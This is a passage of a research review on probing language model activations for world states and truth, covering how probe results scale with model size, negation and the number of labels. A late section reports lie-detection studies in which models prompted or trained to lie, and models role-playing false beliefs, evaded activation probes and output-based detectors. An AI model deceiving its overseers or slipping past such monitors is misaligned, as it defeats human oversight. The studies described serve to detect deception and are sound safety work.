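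Gurnee and Tegmark also found that accuracy rose with size in the Pythia family, from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. They suspect that the large gap between the Pythia and Llama-2 models comes from training data, since the Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens and the Llama-2 models on 2 trillion. If so, comparing a small Pythia model with a large Llama-2 model would overstate the effect of size.

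Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, did little or no better than linear ones. On the 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, they raised R² from 0.881 to 0.897 for places worldwide and lowered it from 0.219 to 0.204 for New York. In the first Othello experiments, by contrast, nonlinear probes did much better than linear ones.

A probe could score well even if the model represents only which country a place is in, because the probe can learn each country's coordinates from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured proximity error, the fraction of other places whose predicted positions are closer to that place's true location than its own predicted position is. Guessing gives an error of 0.5.

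Leaving the country out of the probe's training data raised the error from 0.071 to 0.170 in the smallest Llama-2 and from 0.071 to 0.164 in the largest. The probes often put places in a left-out country in the correct direction relative to other places, but at the wrong absolute position. For New York boroughs, the error rose from 0.331 to 0.473 in the smallest model, which is close to guessing, and from 0.262 to 0.433 in the largest. A tenfold increase in model size therefore barely improved transfer to a new country, even though it improved the ordinary R². Dates of historical figures transferred much better, with errors of 0.133 and 0.119 when the probe had seen no one from the century being tested.

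### Probing a model as it trains

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, followed world-state probes through training. Their world is an 8-by-8 grid in which a robot moves, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. They trained a transformer with 350 million weights on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. Each program came after five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran. The training text never included the grids in between, which are the hidden world states.

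Training had three phases. In the first half, the model wrote repetitive programs, and only about 10 percent of them did what the grids required. In the third quarter, its programs became more varied and the share of correct ones rose to 25 percent. In the last quarter, that share rose to over 90 percent.

Jin and Rinard had the model write programs about every 5 percent of training and saved its activations, averaged over all layers. They trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle, and took the geometric mean of the three accuracies. Probe accuracy was erratic in the first phase, reached its lowest point in the second and rose steadily in the third. During the second half of training, the linear probe's accuracy correlated closely with the share of correct programs, with an R² of 0.904. Both were rising over only about ten checkpoints,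 so this correlation is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

Each checkpoint supplies its own test programs, so the difficulty of the probe's task changes during training, which can make the early scores misleading. A fifth of the way through, the model answered every problem with the same program, nine instructions to pick up a marker. The robot never moves in that program, so a probe can easily predict its state, and the high accuracy at that point comes from the poor quality of the programs.

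Jin and Rinard's control addresses this and the more general worry that the activations contain only a list of instructions, which the probe learns to execute. They kept the activations but changed what the instructions meant, recalculated the robot's states, and trained new probes on the new labels. One version swapped the meanings of left and right turns, and the other changed the meanings of all five instructions. If the model had stored only the instructions, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones.

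| Probe at the end of training | Original meanings (%) | Left and right swapped (%) | All meanings changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Probes were more accurate with the original meanings than with the swapped ones in every row. This gap was absent in the first phase and grew later, so it is a better sign of onset than raw accuracy. It is also small. The linear probe scored 63.2 percent with the original meanings, which is 5.9 points higher than with swapped turns and 10.1 higher than with the complete change, so most of its accuracy does not depend on the model having learned the correct meanings. However, swapping left and right mostly mirrors the robot's path, so a probe could derive many of the new states from the original ones. A small gap is therefore compatible with a real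 representation of the state.

Jin and Rinard describe the change in probe accuracy during training as a phase transition, but their linear probe reached only 63.2 percent by the end, well below the near-perfect scores in Othello and chess. Averaging over layers may have hidden a better score at one layer.

No Othello or chess study appears to have run board probes on successive checkpoints of the same model. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) comes closest, but it tracks predicted moves instead of activations. In one example position, the model learned to move its own pieces before it learned to choose the right piece. It learned to produce one legal move before it could identify every legal move, and it learned each skill on familiar kinds of boards before unfamiliar ones. Most of the change came early, followed by slow improvement. A linear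 distinction between "mine" and "yours" could plausibly appear in the activations before a complete board does, but predicted moves alone can't show this.

### Accurate probes and incoherent worlds

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a network can choose legal moves and pass a state probe without a coherent model of its world. In some games, legal moves are weak evidence of such a model. For example, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A network that always gives each column a probability of one seventh ignores the board, but its predictions are legal in more than 99 percent of positions.

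Their two metrics instead compare longer continuations:

- Sequence compression starts with two histories that lead to the same state, such as two Othello openings that reach the same board. The model should accept the same continuations after both.
- Sequence distinction starts with histories that lead to different states. The model should accept the continuations that are legal in the first but not the second, and reject them in the second.

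To measure distinction, Vafa and colleagues use the shortest continuations that tell the two states apart. Recall is the share of these that the model also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of the continuations the model treats as distinguishing that actually distinguish the states. For compression, they report only precision. Two identical states have no true distinguishing continuations, so a pair of histories scores 1 if the model treats both alike on the tested continuations and 0 if it makes any false distinction. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each token a probability above 0.01.

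The metrics were applied to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A linear probe on the last layer had to identify the current intersection out of 4,580.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
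| Shortest paths with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A probe can read the current location from the random-walk model almost perfectly, but the model passes the compression test only half the time. Both results are possible because an activation vector can also contain information about the route taken, which the probe ignores but later computation may use. Compression is also a strict test, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the map is wrong.

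The failures have practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 percent of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99 to 69 percent. The random-walk model's share stayed at 99 percent, and was still 74 percent when they replaced three quarters of the turns.

In Othello, the objection applies mainly to the model trained on championship games. It failed to group most pairs of openings that reach the same board, and its play broke down as soon as Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves. The model trained on synthetic games did well on both metrics and played almost perfectly after such moves. The player-relative linear probe also works well on this model, so the probe's results are consistent with the stricter tests.

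Vafa and colleagues say that existing measures made the two Othello models look similar. That is true of legal moves and of linear probes with the old labels, but Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probes got about six of the 64 squares wrong on the championship model and only one on the synthetic model. Per-square accuracy can therefore be high even when the decoded board usually contains an error, so a world-state criterion that required the complete board to be correct would be met later.

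Increasing model size improves some of these test results more than others. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles with three people. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3, accuracy on fully specified puzzles rose from 0.85 to 0.98 and distinction recall rose from 0.23 to 0.57, but compression precision rose only from 0.18 to 0.25.

Yuan and Søgaard's results also suggest that predicting one move is too easy a test. After training on all the synthetic games, their models had error rates below 0.1 percent for one move but between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when they had to generate two. If errors on the two moves were independent, a rate of 0.1 percent per move would give only about 0.2 percent for both. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* does not explain the difference, which could come from either the models or the way the second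 move was generated.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models on adversarial move sequences, chosen to expose errors that ordinary games might miss. Some of its methods use a linear probe to decode the board and measure how far the result differs from the true board. This tests the probe on difficult move histories as well as typical games.

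## Truth probes in smaller and larger language models

Probes for places and dates worked somewhat better in larger language models. The evidence on truth probes is harder to interpret, because a well-known failure involved a 33-billion-parameter model, while probes on a 13-billion-parameter model later transferred well.

### Early probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer they tried in LLaMA-2-7B, the probe classified 83 percent of the sentences correctly.

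Few of these sentences contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe for the 60-layer LLaMA-30B, which has 33 billion parameters despite its name, and added sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50 percent. These are the percentages correct:

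| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training | Companies | Negated companies, no negations in training | Negated companies, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences did worse than guessing in five of six tests. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had probably learned another feature that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". They doubted that more data would fully solve the problem, because people can label only sentences whose truth is clear to them, and among those sentences truth nearly coincides with properties like "commonly believed".

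They found a similar weakness in contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2022 as a way to train a probe without truth labels. CCS uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. A probe that merely detects the word "not" can do both. At the last layer of LLaMA-30B, the CCS probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, though about half of each group was true. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 percent.

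Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation. The subtraction may not have worked here because the reported probes had a hidden layer. Subtracting the averages removes the difference that a linear probe would pick up most easily, but a nonlinear probe can use other differences between the groups.

### LLaMA-2 at three sizes

Marks and Tegmark returned to the problem with linear probes, simpler statements and three sizes of LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each of their main datasets follows a fixed template:

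- 1,496 statements that a city is in a certain country, plus their negations.
- 354 translations of Spanish words, plus their negations.
- 1,980 statements that one number is larger than another and 1,980 that one is smaller, using numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine.
- 1,500 pairs of city statements joined by "and", and 1,500 joined by "or".

They also tested the probes on three messier collections of claims from earlier work. They chose simple facts for the templates because they wanted to study how a model represents truth, which requires a model that has learned the facts.

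To choose where to probe, Marks and Tegmark, in "The Geometry of Truth", ran a model on a true statement ("The city of Toronto is in Canada") and stored its activations. They then ran it on a false version, with Chicago in place of Toronto, and swapped in the stored activations one at a time. Some of the swaps that moved the model's answer towards "TRUE" were at the end of the statement, including the full stop, so they probed there.

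They first applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was the opposite of the direction for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction.

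This analysis shows only the most prominent differences. The 7B model could also have a weaker truth direction that a trained probe would find, so the clusters alone don't show that the model lacks one.

The transfer tests are more direct. Marks and Tegmark found that probes generally transferred well in the 13B and 70B models and less well in the 7B model. In the two larger models, logistic regression, mass-mean and CCS probes trained on both kinds of number comparison all classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly. The choice of method mattered more at 7B, where mass-mean probes did worse than the other two.

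Marks and Tegmark tested interventions on Spanish translations. They added a probe's direction to the model's activations to make it judge false statements true, and subtracted the direction to make it judge true statements false. They scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete change of verdict).

| Training data | Method | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
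|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
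| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |

With logistic regression, model size made a large difference. The probe trained on both comparison sets scored 0.07 at turning false into true in the 13B model and 0.54 in the 70B model. But with mass-mean probes, three of the four false-to-true scores were lower in the 70B model. The 13B model evidently had a direction that strongly affected its answers, but logistic regression mostly missed it.

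The 70B scores may also understate how much the truth directions affect that model's answers. In the swapping experiments, the model gathered information about a whole statement at the final full stop for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations, and the interventions used Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark give no intervention scores for the 7B model, so these results can't show at what size the directions begin to affect a model's answers.

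### Truth and close association

Marks and Tegmark explain the opposite directions by supposing that a model represents both truth and a second feature, which might be "close association". Beijing, for example, is more closely associated with China than with France.

| Statement | Truth, t | Close association, a |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China. | +1 | +1 |
| Beijing is in France. | −1 | −1 |
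| Beijing is not in China. | −1 | +1 |
| Beijing is not in France. | +1 | −1 |

The two features match on every affirmative statement and differ on every negated one, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish them.

We can work out the consequences with a small model. Suppose the activations are x = αt·u + βa·v plus random noise, where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and α and β are the strengths of truth and association. The direction from false to true is then αu + βv for affirmative statements and αu − βv for negated ones. The cosine of the angle between these directions is

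(α² − β²) / (α² + β²).

The directions are nearly opposite (cosine close to −1) if association is much stronger than truth, perpendicular if the two are equally strong, and nearly the same if truth is much stronger.

The next table shows how well a mass-mean probe with unlimited training data would separate true from false negated statements. Here β is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction.

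| Strength of truth, α | Cosine | AUROC on negations, trained on affirmative statements | AUROC on negations, trained equally on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When α rises from 0.9 to 1.1, AUROC in the third column jumps from 0.21 to 0.79, so a representation of truth that strengthens gradually can seem to appear suddenly. A probe can also fail completely on negations even when the model represents truth quite clearly. At α = 0.5, training only on affirmative statements gives an AUROC of 0 on negations. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives nearly 1, because association then cancels out of the difference between the averages.

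The same arithmetic may explain why extra training data helped so little in Levinstein and Herrmann's test on negated facts. They added 550 negated sentences to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, about 3 percent of the total. If a share q of the training data is negated, the mass-mean direction becomes αu + (1 − 2q)βv, so with q = 0.03 the association term keeps 94 percent of its weight. Their nonlinear probe needn't behave like this, but its training also put little weight on the negations.

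Across its layers, LLaMA-2-13B shows the sequence predicted from the small model. In early layers, the direction from false to true city statements is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions are perpendicular by layer 12 and aligned in later layers. The reversed probes that Poulis and colleagues found in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fit the same account. For number comparisons, the association-like feature might be whether the first number is larger. If it is, "larger than" statements are true and "smaller than" statements are false.

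A truth probe might also measure only how probable the text is. Probability behaves much like close association, since "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the sentence false. In the 70B model, truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.85 for city statements but −0.63 for their negations. Marks and Tegmark's probes for distinguishing likely from unlikely text worked on plain Spanish translations, where the correlation was 0.95, but did worse than guessing on some datasets with a negative correlation. Probes that transfer to negations must therefore use more than probability.

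### Two truth directions in models from 7 billion parameters

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, estimated both directions from data. They approximated the activation vector of each statement as

μ + τt_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses for negated ones. This is the two-feature account in another notation, with τp in the place of close association, and ordinary least squares gives both vectors directly.

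In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, t_G separated true from false statements across affirmative and negated sentences with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fitting, the AUROC for t_P was close to 1 on affirmative sentences and close to 0 on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in five other models, including Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B.

To check how much of the structure these two directions capture, they removed differences between datasets and averaged the activations within each class. The first two principal components accounted for more than 60 percent of the variance that remained, compared with only about 10 percent in the raw activations. A direction can separate true from false statements almost perfectly and still account for a small part of the variation in the activations.

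With both directions removed from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements but no longer worked on other topics. So a high score on city statements alone could come entirely from city-specific features, even in a model that also has a general truth direction.

Some apparent transfer failures come from the cut-off rather than the direction. Their classifier's only errors on the city statements were about 200 false ones that it labelled true, although every true statement scored higher along t_G than every false one.

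The two directions explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negations, and the explanation doesn't depend on model size. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B both have a general truth direction, which weakens any claim that models with 7 billion parameters are too small to represent truth linearly. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a classifier trained on other topics got 98 percent of "larger than" and 99 percent of "smaller than" statements right, and true and false statements of both kinds separated along t_G. In the larger LLaMA-2-13B, the most prominent directions for the two kinds of statements had been opposite.

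But the explanation does not account for why general truth would be weaker relative to association in one model than in another. Bürger and colleagues also did not test LLaMA-2-7B, the model in which Marks and Tegmark found poor transfer.

### Negation in eight Llama models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, did include that model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on negations of the same statements, so that only the form changed. They repeated this for six topics with four kinds of probe: logistic regression, mass-mean, a linear support vector machine (which finds the boundary with the widest margin) and a small neural network.

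| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-13B-Chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe with no information would pass on about half the topics by chance. If the topics were independent, it would pass on at least four of six about a third of the time, so the middle group's count is weak evidence by itself. A count of zero would happen by chance only once in 64 tries, which suggests that the Llama-2-7B probes were reversed on at least some topics rather than just uninformative.

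In the small model above, AUROC is above 0.5 exactly when truth is stronger than association. If the same holds for the table, it shows on how many topics truth has become stronger than association, and a model that scores 0 of 6 could still have a usable truth direction. Training the probe on a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements would better test whether Llama-2-7B has one.

Another of their measurements does suggest that Llama-2-7B's truth direction is weak. For each layer, they divided the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group, using a mixture of affirmative, negated and compound statements. Association largely cancels out in such a mixture, so the ratio mostly reflects general truth. The ratio peaked clearly at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Llama-2-7B it peaked only for Spanish translations, and there was little separation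 between true and false statements on the other five topics.

The choice of layer could still explain some of the failures. Bao and colleagues probed the Llama-2-13B models at layer 13 of 40, very close to the layer where Marks and Tegmark found perpendicular directions for city statements and their negations. When the directions are perpendicular, a probe trained on one set of statements has an AUROC of about 0.5 on the other, which is chance. The same model might have passed on more topics if it had been probed a few layers later.

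Bao and colleagues attribute the failure on negations to the language models and reject Levinstein and Herrmann's view that the probes were at fault. In support of their explanation, all four kinds of probe failed on Llama-2-7B and succeeded on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards the kind of probe made almost no difference. However, the training data also matter. Training only on affirmative statements confounds truth with association in any model, and *Truth is Universal* shows that balancing the data can fix the problem without changing the model. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes also failed on a model much larger than Llama-2-13B, though they probed only layers 52, 56 and 60, all near the end of the network, and used the token before the full stop.

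To check that the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on statements about classes of animals. On held-out statements, AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression and the support vector machine, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for the mass-mean probe. Even 0.58 is consistent with guessing, because the test set had only about 49 of the dataset's 164 statements, and chance alone would typically move the AUROC by about 0.08. With the trained weights, all four probes scored 1.0.

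This result is reassuring because untrained networks have done much better on some other probing tasks. But it can't show that the probes detect truth rather than word associations. The trained model has learned from its training text both that an anteater is a mammal and that the words "anteater" and "mammal" tend to appear together, and a random network has learned neither.

### Models of the same size

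Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are nearly the same size, but probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B and on four in Llama-3.1-8B, as many as in Llama-2-13B. Probes transferred on one more topic in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than in Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same number of parameters but less training.

Azaria and Mitchell applied the same procedure to two even more closely matched models, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per position. The table gives the percentage of sentences the probe classified correctly at the layer with the best average accuracy.

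| Topic left out of training | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | LLaMA-2-7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.3 | 92.2 |
| Inventions | 72.7 | 89.4 |
| Chemical elements | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Animals | 60.6 | 77.7 |
| Companies | 81.2 | 86.6 |
| Scientific facts | 68.2 | 82.5 |
| Average | 71.0 | 83.0 |

With a cut-off of 75 percent, the probe works on two topics in OPT-6.7B and on five in LLaMA-2-7B. The models are similar in size, so parameter count doesn't determine when the probe starts to work. The topic matters about as much as the model, since the probe did better on cities in OPT-6.7B than on chemical elements in LLaMA-2-7B. The gap between the models' average scores also depends on the layer, falling from 18 points at layer 16 to 10 at layer 20.

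Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the differences between topics come from the training text, which probably contains more about cities and companies than about elements and most animals. Training text may also explain some of the 12-point gap between the models, because a probe can't recover facts that a model never learned. That part of the gap would reflect what each model knows rather than how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark's comparison of LLaMA-2 models is less affected by this problem because their statements are so simple, and it keeps the model family fixed. It is therefore better evidence that size itself helps, but three sizes from one family can't show the size at which probes would begin to work in other models.

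### From false statements to lies

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) covers a much wider range of models, testing four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Lies are harder to study than false statements because the experimenter must also know what the model represents as true. Two detectors were activation probes, one used the probabilities of the model's outputs, and one was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models.

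That improvement didn't carry over to Cooney's 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. Both activation probes and the output-based detector did much worse on these models. The judge remained fairly accurate, at 82 percent when lies and honest answers counted equally, partly because the method for verifying beliefs favoured models whose reasoning revealed them.

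Probes can also fail when models role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the false answers reliably, especially when the probes had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

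The two-feature account suggests a reason. In ordinary text, "true" and "accepted by the speaker" usually agree, just as truth and close association do in affirmative sentences. They disagree when a conspiracy theorist accepts a false claim. Von Klinski and colleagues recommend training data in which truth varies independently of such features. This extends to role-play the approach of balancing affirmative and negated sentences in the training data.

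Researchers still disagree about whether one truth direction can cover different tasks. Bao and colleagues report that probes trained on plain statements transferred well to question answering in Llama-3.1-8B. In contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained on one task to predict whether a model's answer is correct failed on other tasks. Part of the disagreement may come from the standard of success, since beating an AUROC of 0.5 is much easier than matching a probe trained on the new task.

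## How probe error falls with model size and number of labels

Most comparisons of truth probes across model sizes cover two or three models and train each probe on hundreds or thousands of statements. Wu and Wei varied both model size and the number of labels over a much wider range. They trained probes on 20 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. They used ten label counts from 32 to a million and ran each combination three times.

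### Minimal pairs and two probe designs

The statements come from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts that each link a subject to an object through a relation such as "military branch". Wu and Wei wrote one sentence template for each of 37 relations. One true statement is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and its false version names the United States Marine Corps instead. The wrong object is always the right answer for some other subject, so its name alone reveals little about whether the statement is true. Some relations are exceptions, such as given names, where the full name in the sentence often contains the answer. A classifier that used only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85 on that relation.

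The training and test statements share no relations. Marriages and the original languages of films, for example, appear only among the 36,000 test statements.

Wu and Wei compared two probe designs:

- The last-token probe is ordinary logistic regression on one layer at one position. They formatted each statement as a user's message in a chat, so the last token is part of the formatting that follows the statement. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this probe has 3,584 weights.
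- The CC++ probe comes from Constitutional Classifiers++, a system for monitoring language models as they run. At every token it computes one weighted sum over the activations of all layers. It then smooths these scores along the text and takes the highest as the score for the whole statement. On the same model it has 100,352 weights.

### Error and model size

With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error on the seven Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. Wu and Wei fitted a power law to these errors,

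E(N) = A·N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The fit gives A = 0.15, which is the predicted error at 1 billion parameters, and α = 0.22. Each doubling of model size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. No Qwen2.5 model is more than 0.012 from the curve.

The same formula fits the other four families, but with very different slopes. The fifth column follows from α by arithmetic.

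| Family | Sizes probed | Largest ÷ smallest | α, CC++ | Growth in size that halves the error, CC++ | Error multiplied by, per doubling, CC++ | Error multiplied by, per doubling, last-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.405 | 5.5 times | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.335 | 8 times | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.216 | 25 times | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.174 | 54 times | 0.89 | 0.82 |
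| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.104 | 780 times | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The last two rows are weak evidence. A power law fits any two points exactly, so the two OLMo-3 models can't test the formula, and the Ministral-3 models are too close in size for the estimate of 780 to be reliable. To measure the effect of a narrow size range, Wu and Wei refitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models and got values of α from −0.08 to 0.57. The negative value means that a larger model did slightly worse than its smaller neighbour. The slope became stable only when the fitted models differed in size by a factor of about ten, so comparing two neighbouring sizes is a poor way to judge the trend.

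Probe error also varies widely between models with the same number of parameters. At 8 billion parameters, the fitted curves give a CC++ error of 0.057 for Qwen3.5 and 0.106 for OLMo-3. Qwen2.5 needs 72 billion parameters to match Qwen3.5 at 8 billion. Further training lowers the error too. On the versions of Qwen2.5 trained as assistants, the last-token probe's error with 100,000 labels was 0.60 to 0.87 times its error on the base models.

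A power law has no natural starting point, so any onset read from it depends on the chosen criterion. For Qwen2.5 and the CC++ probe, the fitted curve reaches an AUROC of 0.85 at about 0.9 billion parameters, 0.90 at about 6 billion and 0.95 at about 150 billion. (The 7-billion-parameter model in fact narrowly missed 0.90.)

### Error and the number of labels

The size law describes the floor that a probe's error approaches when labels are plentiful. With very few labels, every probe's error is near 0.5, the rate expected from guessing. Wu and Wei therefore wrote the error as the floor plus a remainder, which starts near the full gap between 0.5 and the floor and shrinks as labels are added.

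For each model, they estimated a half-way point D₀, the number of labels at which the probe has covered half that distance. The uncovered fraction after D labels is then D₀ / (D₀ + D). On Qwen2.5, D₀ fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so they replaced the seven separate values with D₀ = B/√N, where B is one constant for the whole family. This gives

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N),

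with B = 3,400 for the CC++ probe on Qwen2.5. The next table compares the half-way points fitted model by model with those that the single constant implies.

| Qwen2.5 model | D₀ fitted to the model, CC++ | D₀ from B/√N, CC++ | D₀ fitted to the model, last-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,177 | 4,900 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 2,036 | 2,760 | 395 |
| 3B | 975 | 1,950 | 127 |
| 7B | 2,132 | 1,240 | 99 |
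| 14B | 846 | 890 | 65 |
| 32B | 1,356 | 600 | 63 |
| 72B | 243 | 400 | 15 |

The formula only roughly approximates a clear trend. Over all 70 combinations of model and label count, its predictions differ from the measured error by a root-mean-square average of 0.030 and by at most 0.115. Giving each model its own half-way point reduces the average difference to 0.017. The square root is also used partly for convenience. When Wu and Wei let the exponent of N vary, the fitted exponent for the CC++ probe was 0.11 for Ministral-3 and 0.64 for Qwen3.5, though a single exponent shared by all five families was 0.47, close to the square root's 0.5.

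Larger models need fewer labels, which is surprising because their activation vectors are longer and so the probe has more weights to fit. The CC++ probe has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest. The truth signal is probably more prominent in the larger model, since if it were equally prominent in both, we would expect the larger probe to need more labels.

### When 1,000 labels hide a working probe

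Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 labelled statements and trains a CC++ probe on the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. For the smallest, N = 0.5, so the floor is 0.15 × 0.5^(−0.22) = 0.175 and D√N is 707. The uncovered fraction is 3,400 / 4,107 = 0.83, and the predicted error is

0.175 + 0.325 × 0.83 = 0.44,

an AUROC of 0.56. For the largest, N = 72, the floor is 0.059 and the uncovered fraction is only 0.29. The predicted error is 0.18 and the AUROC is 0.82. The experimenter would probably conclude that the large model represents truth and the small one doesn't.

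The same calculation for other label counts gives these predicted AUROCs:

| Labels | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

With a million labels, the probe on the smallest model matches the score of the largest model's probe with 1,000. The smallest model already contained the information, but its probe needed more examples to detect it. If an AUROC of 0.75 counts as working, the formula puts the onset at about 24 billion parameters with 1,000 labels and about 0.8 billion with 10,000, so using ten times as many labels lowers the apparent onset by a factor of about 30.

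Adding labels narrows the gap in probe error between the smallest and largest models but doesn't close it. The gap shrinks from 0.26 with 1,000 labels to 0.12 with a million, and the curves are nearly flat by then.

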